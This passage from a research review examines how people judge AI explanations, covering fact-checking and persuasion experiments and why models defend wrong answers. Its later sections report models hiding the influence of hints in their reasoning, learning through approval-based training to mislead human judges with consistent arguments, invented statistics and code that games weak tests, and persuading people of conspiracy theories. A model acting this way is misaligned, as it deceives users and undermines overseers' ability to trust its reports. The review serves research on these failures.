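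As in Shaw and Nave's experiment, no group saw the verdict without the reasons, which is a larger gap in the design. The passages group saw neither a verdict nor an argument, so its advantage might come from the missing verdict, the fuller evidence, or both.

### Political headlines

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with less favourable results for AI fact-checking overall. In it, 2,159 Americans saw 40 real political news stories, half true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some also saw a fact check from ChatGPT (again GPT-3.5), some could click to reveal that fact check, and some saw one written by a person.

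To produce the AI fact checks, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether each headline was likely to be true, without giving it any passages to work from. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called 3 true and 4 false, and was unsure about 13. Berger and colleagues, who reused these data, count the unsure answers as errors, which puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%.

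DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. This score does not measure how well people tell the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who saw ChatGPT's fact checks than among people who saw none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human fact checks raised it by 18 points.

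That contrast reflects ChatGPT's accuracy at least as much as the value of AI explanations in general. The human fact checks always began with the correct answer and also commented on the publisher's reputation. Almost all of their benefit came from true headlines, which people believed 15.6 points more often, while belief in false ones hardly changed. ChatGPT's correct verdicts were nearly all on false headlines, where even the human fact checks made little difference. It was mostly unsure about true headlines, where correct verdicts could have helped. The researchers also collected the human fact-check data about a year after the rest.

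The evidence on wrong verdicts comes from a further analysis that the researchers had not planned in detail. People believed the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false 12.8 points less often than people who saw no fact check. They also believed the two false headlines it was unsure about 9.1 points more often. ChatGPT's typical response to these was that the story was possible but that it had no information about it, which some readers may have taken as mild support. The first effect is based on four headlines and the second on two, so either could depend heavily on the particular stories. ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment can't show what happens when an AI does.

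Among people who could choose whether to see the fact checks, those who looked were 29 percentage points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The fact checks are very unlikely to have caused this. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that these people may already have made up their minds, and looked for confirmation or to see whether the AI was wrong.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants talked to a live chatbot about recent headlines. Wrong verdicts again swayed their beliefs, but the chatbot helped them tell true headlines from false ones, which the 2023 version of ChatGPT had not done. The paper suggests that this chatbot did better because it was set up for fact-checking and could search the web, the headlines were all less than six months old, and participants could converse with it instead of reading a screenshot.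 These three things all changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Separating the explanation from the verdict

The headline experiment has the same gap as Si's, because no group saw ChatGPT's judgement without its reasons. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers rated the truthfulness of statements with and without labels and explanations from a language model. Wrong labels misled people, and those who saw the model's output tended to rate statements as truer than they were. Acceptance rates would not capture this second effect, which is a bias in how people judge the claims rather than the AI. Workers also reported lower confidence when they made mistakes through relying on the model, so they may have sensed that something was wrong, but not strongly enough to reject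 the label.

In *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), 406 people, including crowdworkers and journalists, used a news dashboard that showed an AI's truthfulness rating. Some also saw a written justification for the rating. People rated the version with justifications as more useful and easier to understand. Their median accuracy was also higher with justifications, but individual results varied more, and the paper concludes that explanations do not consistently improve performance. The experiment has limited bearing on AI-written explanations because people wrote the justifications, drawing on the fact-checking site Snopes, to imitate what an ideal system would produce. The results also aren't separated by whether the AI's rating was right, so the higher median doesn't show that justifications helped people tell right ratings from wrong ones.

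*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison that Si's experiment lacks. (The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reported the weak correlation between trust ratings and reliance, includes the same experiment.) Warren and colleagues took eight claims from professional fact-checking sites and had Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, judge each one from two documents. The model was right about four and wrong about four. All 208 participants saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group got only a restatement of the verdict and certainty, another got an explanation of the verdict, and the third got an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Everyone could open the two documents with a click. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

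| What participants saw, with the documents one click away | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Verdict, certainty and explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |

The last two columns are calculated from the rates. The explanation did not change discrimination, and it moved the criterion slightly toward acceptance. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in reliance between the groups, and conclude that explanations need not lead to overreliance when people have access to the evidence. This is a reasonable reading, but the experiment can't rule out a small effect. Use of wrong verdicts rose by 4.0 points, and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found a rise of 4.6 points for answers without sources. With about 70 people in each group, a real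 rise of that size could easily fail a significance test.

The evidence probably did matter. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document, whereas most people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* never clicked on a source. Explanations made people read less of the evidence, with 57% of those who saw explanations of the verdict opening every document, compared with 83% of those who saw no explanations. Participants rated the explanations as more useful when the AI was right (5.5 out of 7) than when it was wrong (4.8), and some wrote that the explanations had helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. In a pilot that asked only whether each claim was true, several people read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI.

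These numbers are also hard to compare with Si's because participants here had the option to do more research. Someone with doubts could decline the verdict without choosing the opposite one, while Si's participants had to call the claim true or false. This may partly explain why people accepted 39.5% of wrong verdicts here, compared with 57% among Si's readers who had both passages and an explanation.

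None of the explanations in Si's, DeVerna's or Warren's studies came from a leading system of 2025 or 2026. A more accurate system, especially one with web search, would give people fewer errors to catch, so by the arithmetic above its explanations would compare better with passages. But the remaining errors might be harder to catch. Readers in Si's experiment who had only an explanation relied mainly on GPT-3.5's self-contradictions, and a model that argued consistently for a wrong verdict would not provide that clue.

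## What makes a wrong explanation convincing to a reader

A reader who can't check the facts in an explanation has to judge it by other signs, such as how smoothly it reads, whether its reasons seem to support the answer, and whether the answer matches what they already think. Psychologists studied several of these cues long before chatbots existed, mostly using one-line statements, requests between strangers, or explanations that people produced themselves. Until someone tests these cues in paragraphs written by a language model, we can only infer that the results apply there too.

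### A test with deliberately wrong explanations

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment that bears on several of these cues. GPT-3, an early language model, explained why each of 28 news headlines and 28 trivia statements was true, and why each was false. Danry and colleagues call the explanation that supports the wrong verdict deceptive. They kept the explanations that stayed closest to the statement and were least repetitive, so the experiment tested GPT-3 near its best.

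The 1,192 participants each rated 20 headlines or 20 trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), which gave 23,840 observations. After each rating they saw the AI's feedback, about half of which was wrong, and could revise their rating. Some participants got a verdict with an explanation. Others got only a verdict, a group that Si's fact-checking experiment didn't include.

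Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines more when they came with explanations. The coefficients there are −1.72 for the verdict and −0.72 for the explanation, but they may be measured relative to the effects on false headlines, since a plain drop of 2.44 points would be very large on a scale that spans only four. With trivia, wrong verdicts again changed people's beliefs substantially, but Danry and colleagues detected no added effect from explanations. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), reports only the headline results, so it doesn't show how much the effect depends on the material.

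Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading them, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. They had not planned this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may be more novel or emotionally striking. A simpler possibility is that participants already leaned toward the right rating, so an honest explanation had little room to move them, while a deceptive one could push them across most of the scale. In that case, the larger change would not be evidence that the deceptive explanations were better argued. The analysis also treats a participant's 20 ratings as independent, which probably makes all these effects look more certain than they are.

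### Ease of reading

People tend to judge a statement true more often when it is easy to take in, which psychologists call processing fluency. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background, some in highly visible colours like blue and red and others in fainter ones like yellow. The students judged the fainter statements true at chance level and the clearer ones significantly more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process, and Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found an average effect of 0.49 across 70 studies of repetition.

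Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. After combining their results with earlier ones, they concluded that the colour effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. This classic demonstration is therefore weaker evidence that easy reading makes statements seem true than its fame suggests, though the evidence on repetition remains much stronger.

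*Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that people treat ease as a sign of truth because the two usually go together in their experience. In one of its three experiments, participants first practised on material where ease was associated with falsehood, and the usual tendency to judge easy statements true then reversed. In another, participants learned the reversed association from colour contrast and applied it to repeated statements.

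If the habit comes from experience, it could mislead people who read AI text. A person usually needs some knowledge of a subject to write clearly about it, but a language model can write just as smoothly when its answer is wrong. This is an inference that none of the experiments covered here tested, because a test would need explanations that differ only in how smoothly they read.

The nearest evidence for AI text comes from post hoc correlations reported by Danry and colleagues. When deceptive explanations claimed that a true headline was false, those that scored as easier to read lowered belief in the headline slightly more. Longer ones lowered it less, by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale for every ten extra words. Neither feature mattered for false headlines. There were at most 28 deceptive explanations to compare, so a few unusual ones could have produced these patterns. Steyvers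 and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answer.

### Reasons that carry no information

An explanation might persuade people just by being there. The usual evidence is a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues in which a stranger asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the request was small, adding the empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as giving a real one. When the request was larger, the empty reason worked no better than giving none. Langer and colleagues attributed the result to mindlessness, meaning that people respond to the form of a reason without considering its content.

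Letting someone use a photocopier is a small favor and partly a matter of manners, so the photocopier study is weak evidence about belief. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested the idea in a small laboratory study of a program that recommended food. Participants reported about as much trust when the explanations carried no information as when they were real. But the study measured how much people said they trusted the program, not how much they relied on it.

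People seem to give some weight to the mere presence of reasons and some to their content. For text by language models, the evidence that mere presence matters is indirect. Some participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* said that they had rejected an answer because it came without reasons. But two results suggest that presence alone isn't enough. In the same experiment, explanations that contradicted themselves lost most of their persuasive effect, and the trivia results of Danry and colleagues show that a reason can be present without adding anything to a bare verdict. To find out how much weight people give to presence and to content, researchers would have to compare a real explanation with an equally long and fluent text that gives no reasons.

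### A sense of understanding

Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to write out how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying. Koehler's 1991 review covered experiments in which people explained why a hypothesis might be true and became more confident that it was.

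In both cases, people produced the explanations themselves. This raised their confidence in the hypothesis in Koehler's experiments and exposed how little they knew in Rozenblit and Keil's. Even together, these findings don't establish that reading an AI's explanation gives people a false sense of understanding and so makes them overconfident. Someone who reads a finished explanation without having to explain anything may keep an illusion of understanding because nothing tests it.

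The results of experiments with AI text are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. The explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* raised people's confidence and left them less inclined to ask follow-up questions, but the study didn't measure their understanding of the topic, either by self-rating or by test.

Danry and colleagues asked participants how much they knew about each topic. Among people who saw deceptive explanations, those who rated themselves more knowledgeable believed false headlines more strongly. This link did not appear among people who saw only wrong verdicts, nor did it appear for true headlines or trivia. Danry and colleagues suggest that people who claim knowledge overestimate their ability to evaluate what the AI tells them. However, participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing wrong explanation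 could instead have made them feel well informed, which would be the illusion of understanding. The experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities.

Being more reflective did not clearly protect people either. Participants who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer, were not significantly less affected by wrong feedback on headlines. The test had only three questions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

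### Whether the reasons support the conclusion

Even a reader who knows nothing about a topic can sometimes see that a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given. Danry and colleagues classified an explanation as logically valid if the verdict would have to be true whenever the explanation was. One invalid explanation gave the poll's sponsor as the reason a true headline about falling approval ratings was false. The sponsor might be a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the result false.

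Danry and colleagues found that participants believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the explanation supporting the headline was logically invalid. Adding an explanation to a wrong verdict had increased belief by as much, so the bad logic may have cancelled much of that increase. Validity had no significant effect for true headlines or false trivia statements. One significant result out of three is too little to support the researchers' conclusion that teaching people to recognise invalid arguments would help protect them.

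Logical validity is also an unreliable guide to whether an AI's verdict is right. The true headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland" came with two explanations. The deceptive one was that Biden had never visited troops in Poland, which is false but would settle the matter if it were true. The honest one was that he had been in Poland in March, which doesn't prove that he visited troops. Someone who judged the two on logic alone would choose the wrong one. The researchers deliberately kept roughly equal numbers of valid and invalid explanations on the honest and deceptive sides, so logic could not help participants separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Rejecting every invalid explanation would have lowered both H and F. Checking logic helps only where an AI's wrong answers come with worse reasoning than its right ones.

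Readers' impressions of the logic may matter as much as the logic itself. Danry and colleagues had GPT-4, a later model, estimate how strongly the public would think each claim in an explanation supported the verdict. Deceptive explanations with higher scores changed readers' beliefs more, but GPT-4's estimates of how believable the claims were had no significant effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because the scores are a model's guesses about readers and the researchers ran the analysis after seeing the main results.

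### Agreement with the conclusion

People may also approve of an explanation because they like its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this with 400 moral scenarios, each an image with a short description. GPT-4V, a model that can read images, wrote step-by-step reasoning that led to a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted one flaw in the rest by removing an important step, making a step contradict an earlier one, or inserting a detail found in neither the image nor the description.

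Each of 800 participants saw one explanation with its verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system. They reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of sound explanations. If these responses are treated like the acceptance rates earlier in this report, d′ is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for missing steps. Participants were prompted to look for errors, so readers without that prompt would probably notice fewer.

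Missing steps are hard to notice because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. Some participants may also have thought a missing step was too obvious to state, which is often a reasonable judgment. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common flaw in unaltered explanations from six models, although GPT-5.2, one of the six, did most of the classification.

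The verdict was right in half of the cases, meaning it matched the label in the collection the scenarios came from. The labels record what annotators agreed on, and participants mostly shared the annotators' view. Comparing the results for right and wrong verdicts shows how strongly people's agreement with a verdict affected their view of the reasoning.

| Reasoning | Right verdict: error reported | Right verdict: agreement (1–7) | Wrong verdict: error reported | Wrong verdict: agreement (1–7) |
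|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 5.86 | 27% | 2.54 |
| Missing step | 31% | 5.15 | 48% | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 82% | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 4.68 | 78% | 2.07 |

Park and colleagues conclude that people often overlook flaws in reasoning when they agree with its outcome. The table supports the slightly different conclusion that disagreement made people readier to report errors, whether or not the reasoning was flawed. Averaged over the three flaws, participants reported about 46% of the real errors when the verdict was right and they were likely to agree with it, and 69% when it was wrong and they were likely to disagree. They also reported errors in 4% of the explanations that had none when they were likely to agree, and in 27% when they were likely to disagree. They were therefore no better at telling flawed explanations from sound ones when they were likely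 to disagree, and may have been worse (d′ was 1.12, compared with 1.64), though that difference could be chance. Their reluctance to report an error, measured by c, clearly fell, from 0.93 to 0.05.

In this experiment, flaws in the AI's reasoning mainly lowered people's agreement with its right verdicts, by 0.7 to 1.2 points. They changed agreement with wrong verdicts by less than half a point in either direction, partly because people already disagreed with those verdicts. The gap between agreement with right and wrong verdicts narrowed from 3.3 points when the reasoning was sound to between 2.2 and 2.6 when it was flawed.

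On average, people who noticed a planted flaw rated their trust at 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations. Park and colleagues plausibly infer that an unnoticed error leaves trust intact, but the study didn't assign participants to notice or miss the error. People who already distrusted the system or disliked the verdict would have been more inclined to report a flaw.

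The study also varied the wording, using phrases such as "it is evident that" in some explanations and "perhaps" in others. People reported errors in 40.5% of the confident explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These rates appear to include the sound explanations, since the average for flawed ones alone would be about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, rather than worse at finding them.

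Even people who know their subject can be swayed when an AI agrees with them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team settled on its own answer to a question, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer to be scored. When a team's first answer was wrong and at least one AI had the right one, the team failed to switch to it only 3.9% of the time. But in the 31 cases where one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Teams also abandoned a right first answer less often when an AI agreed with it (0.5% of cases) than when none did (12.9%).

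Gor and colleagues call the first of these results confirmation bias. Some of it may be sensible, because a matching second opinion is evidence, and the teams could not know that this was one of the rare cases where it misled them. Like the participants in the moral scenarios, they treated agreement as a reason to stop looking, which helped or harmed them depending on whether their first view was right.

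### Signs of a right answer and signs people trust

Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of each explanation in the tournament. Programs computed 49 of them from the text, such as its length and whether it contained quotation marks, and GPT-4o rated the other eight, such as whether the reasoning was coherent. The researchers then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and which of two explanations a team would select.

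The best predictors of a right answer were GPT-4o's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy), cited specific clues as evidence (74%) and showed knowledge of the subject (74%), and of how coherent it was (72%). Calling every answer right would have been accurate about 59% of the time. The best predictors of people's choices were quotation marks (70%), similarity in meaning to the question (66%) and words shared with the question (63%), against 50% for guessing. These three features were poor predictors of whether the answer was right. Citing specific clues was the only feature that ranked high in predicting both right answers and people's choices.

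The comparison doesn't show that these readers ignored better signs they could have used, such as understanding and coherence. GPT-4o may have known the answers to many of the questions, in which case its rating of "understanding" would partly reflect whether the answer was right. A reader who doesn't know the answer can't judge that, but can easily see whether an explanation quotes the question. Coherence is the most promising exception, because a reader can sometimes judge it without knowing the subject.

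The comparison is also observational, so teams may have chosen an answer because they recognised it rather than because of features of its explanation. A researcher coded recordings of the discussions and found that teams had relied on an AI's explanation in only 4.4% of the revised answers, compared with about 55% for agreement between the two AIs and about a third for their own knowledge. Players with less expertise would presumably rely on explanations more, but none took part in the tournament.

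Players switched away from wrong answers about 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues. In one round, an AI agreed with a team's answer at 95% confidence, while a second AI gave a different answer at 80% and quoted the question in its explanation. One player said "I trust [the second AI's] citation more", and the team switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct. The players had the question in front of them, so they could see that the citation was accurate. Quotations were a less reliable sign of a correct answer in Si's experiment, where they also made wrong explanations more persuasive.

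## How AI systems come to write convincing defences of wrong answers

In several of these experiments, researchers told a model to defend a wrong answer. Chatbots also defend wrong answers that nobody told them to give, as GPT-3.5 did in Si's fact-checking experiment. How a model comes to write such a defence affects which clues to the error remain in the text.

### The explanation follows the answer

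A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and each depends on the text so far. If the model starts a reply by calling a claim false, the most likely continuation is an argument that it is false. Similarly, if a user asks why an answer is correct, the model is likely to argue that it is, because the wording of the question implies it.

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) reports a small test of this tendency, in which GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model were asked to explain 20 demonstrably wrong actions by an automated agent in an energy task. GPT-4o and Claude each fluently justified 16 of the 20, and Gemini justified 19. With so few cases, the true rates could lie between about 58% and 99%, and the differences between models may be due to chance. The explanations cited correct figures but presented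 wrong actions as, for instance, caution about costs, so a reader who checked every number would have found no error.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. An unfaithful explanation may still give good reasons, but faithfulness determines whether the text shows the cause of an error. If a model misremembers a date and faithfully reports its calculation, readers can check the date. If it instead settles on an answer because the user seemed to favour it, then produces an argument to fit, the explanation leaves out the cause of the error.

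An AI system can write a convincing defence of a wrong answer without intending to deceive. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares such defences to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain lesions give false reasons for their behaviour and sincerely believe them. It also cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 finding that healthy people invent reasons for their choices. The comparison is only an analogy, since it leaves open whether a model believes anything.

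Asking a model afterwards why it went wrong does not reliably reveal the cause. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models were asked to identify a teenager's writing, then told the right answer and asked to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and 68 of its 114 explanations mentioned stereotyping. Yet in separate sessions it was the least accurate of the six and the most confident. The experiment did not test whether a model would do better in the same conversation after criticising itself.

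### Reasoning written before the answer

Many recent models write a reasoning trace before they answer, but *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that this order doesn't show that the reasoning produced the answer. The reasoning is post-hoc if the conclusion was already fixed when the model wrote it. To test for this, the researchers cut traces short after each sentence and had the model answer at once. If the answer stayed the same without the later sentences, those sentences had probably played no part in it.

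Another test is to add a hint to the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 used hints such as an answer attributed to an expert. The hints systematically changed models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

In a 2025 experiment described by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning models disclose hints that change their answers. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so a long trace is not evidence that the model disclosed what influenced it. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed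 to. It learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most scenarios it mentioned the hints in less than 2% of its traces. Instead, it often argued that the wrong answer was right. In Anthropic's illustration, a hint suggests that fish increases cancer risk, and the model writes a long argument that it does.

Young repeated the test with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rates also depended on the scoring method, differing by up to 12.9 percentage points across three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases.

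People who use a chatbot often read only its final reply. Young counted keywords and found that about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint but only about 28.6% of the replies did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases from the same data in which a model had adopted the wrong answer that a hint suggested. In 55.4% of them, the trace acknowledged the hint and the reply did not. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, the model that supplied the wrong film answers in Marcoccia's experiments. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their replies. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a keyword count, since traces typically run to thousands of words or word fragments and so have far more room than replies to mention the hint. Still, in these cases, someone who reads only the reply sees an argument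 for a wrong answer and no mention of the hint behind it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model was given. The hint might lead the model to consider an option and then find reasons for it that do affect the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the stricter view that nobody should treat written reasoning as a sufficient account of how a model reasoned without separate verification. This dispute matters less to someone deciding whether to accept an answer than to researchers, because on either view the text may omit a reason to doubt the answer.

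### Contradictory answers without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, and Anthropic lists this among the limits of its experiment. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions instead in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers no to both must be wrong about one of them.

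In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 63% of 200 attempts. One of these replies argued that "south of" has no meaning for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of the two arguments might accept it.

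Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions only if the model was consistently much less accurate on one of them and leaned toward yes or no on similar questions. The share of flagged pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers acknowledge that different wording might lead a model to recall different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. But in a median of 18% of flagged pairs, the models used the same facts but changed the argument, which faulty recall can't explain.

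More reasoning did not always help. With little room to reason, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined some questions for lack of information. With much more, it sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no, and its share of flagged pairs rose slightly. Like Marcoccia's participants who had access to an AI, it gave a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know".

### When training rewards approval

Developers usually train a model further on people's ratings of its replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. This training can't be the only source of the contradictions above, because a version of the Llama model without it produced more of them (3.25% of pairs) than a related version with it (2.09%). But it can encourage convincing wrong answers, because a rater may approve an answer that only looks correct, and the model then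 receives the same reward as for a correct one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this training affected people's judgments of a model's outputs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering judged the model's answers to two-option questions about long passages, and were shown its arguments for those answers. Ten students experienced in programming judged whether its programs were correct, and could write and run their own tests. For each task, the judges evaluated outputs on 250 questions from before and after training, without being told which were which. The researchers tried two sources of training feedback for the passage questions. For programs, they used a few simple tests in place of human approval, because judges in a pilot had relied on such tests.

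The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three set-ups. The table shows how people's judgements changed. Its column on wrong outputs covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Outputs and feedback | Time limit | Approval of all outputs | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Mistaken judgements, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, feedback from the same kind of task | 3 minutes | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
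| Answers, feedback from general chatbot ratings | 3 minutes | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

If the share of correct outputs did not change, these figures imply that, per 100 outputs, people approved about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong ones in the three set-ups. Their approvals of right ones changed by about −5, +1 and 0. People therefore became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Adding an explanation to an answer has generally raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, whereas this training raised acceptance almost only of wrong outputs. In the first set-up, people ended up making more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

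The judges spent as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, in one case arguing first for one option and then for the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, such as made-up statistics, was more convincing. Si's readers had relied most on self-contradiction when they had only an explanation, so this kind of training can remove the errors that readers are best at noticing. Wrong programs also became harder to read but still passed the few tests that judges wrote.

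When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed feedback, rather than further training, probably caused the misleading answers. Judges had three minutes, which is not enough to read a passage of several thousand words, and they would presumably have caught more errors with more time. But the researchers note that the people whose ratings train and rank commercial models are often untrained and spend about a minute on a reply. The models were also small by current standards, and the result for programs comes from ten students and is only just statistically significant.

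### Training for text that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) show that training can also make text easier to judge. They call a solution legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check, whether or not it reflects how the model found the answer. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be legible, and legibility may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether an answer is right.

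"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" reports an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to judge each solution to a school maths problem, without a calculator or scratch paper. Rewarding a model only for correct final answers made it much better at maths, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. This is compatible with Wen's finding that training on correctness reduced misleading output, because a reward for correctness gives a model no incentive either to make errors persuasive or to keep its solutions readable.

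Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded a model for solutions that were correct and that convinced a smaller model trained to recognise wrong ones. As training went on, people judged the solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. Training for correctness alone produced even more correct solutions. The main comparison used 15,983 judgements by 71 people. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model, so someone who approved every solution would have scored 50%.

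The researchers had also trained the model to write convincing wrong solutions on request. These became subtler over time, and people judged them less accurately in a pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. Its ten participants saw the versions in order over a month and may have tired or improved with practice. The training also depended on maths problems with known answers. Where nobody can easily establish the right answer, developers have to go back to rewarding what raters approve of.

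### Instructions that favour error

A model can also argue for something false because it was instructed to. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes theoretical advantages for both honest and deceptive persuaders. True explanations fit together and fit the evidence, while a false position often has inconsistencies to hide. But a deceptive persuader can tailor its arguments to look consistent without being constrained by the facts.

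Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. A separate automated fact check rated 91% of the theories false, so the model arguing against a theory was nearly always defending the correct position. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

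| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Except in the third row, the two sides were about equally persuasive or the advantage went either way. Participants also rated GPT-4o's arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already half believed. However, the true side produced more of the largest shifts. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

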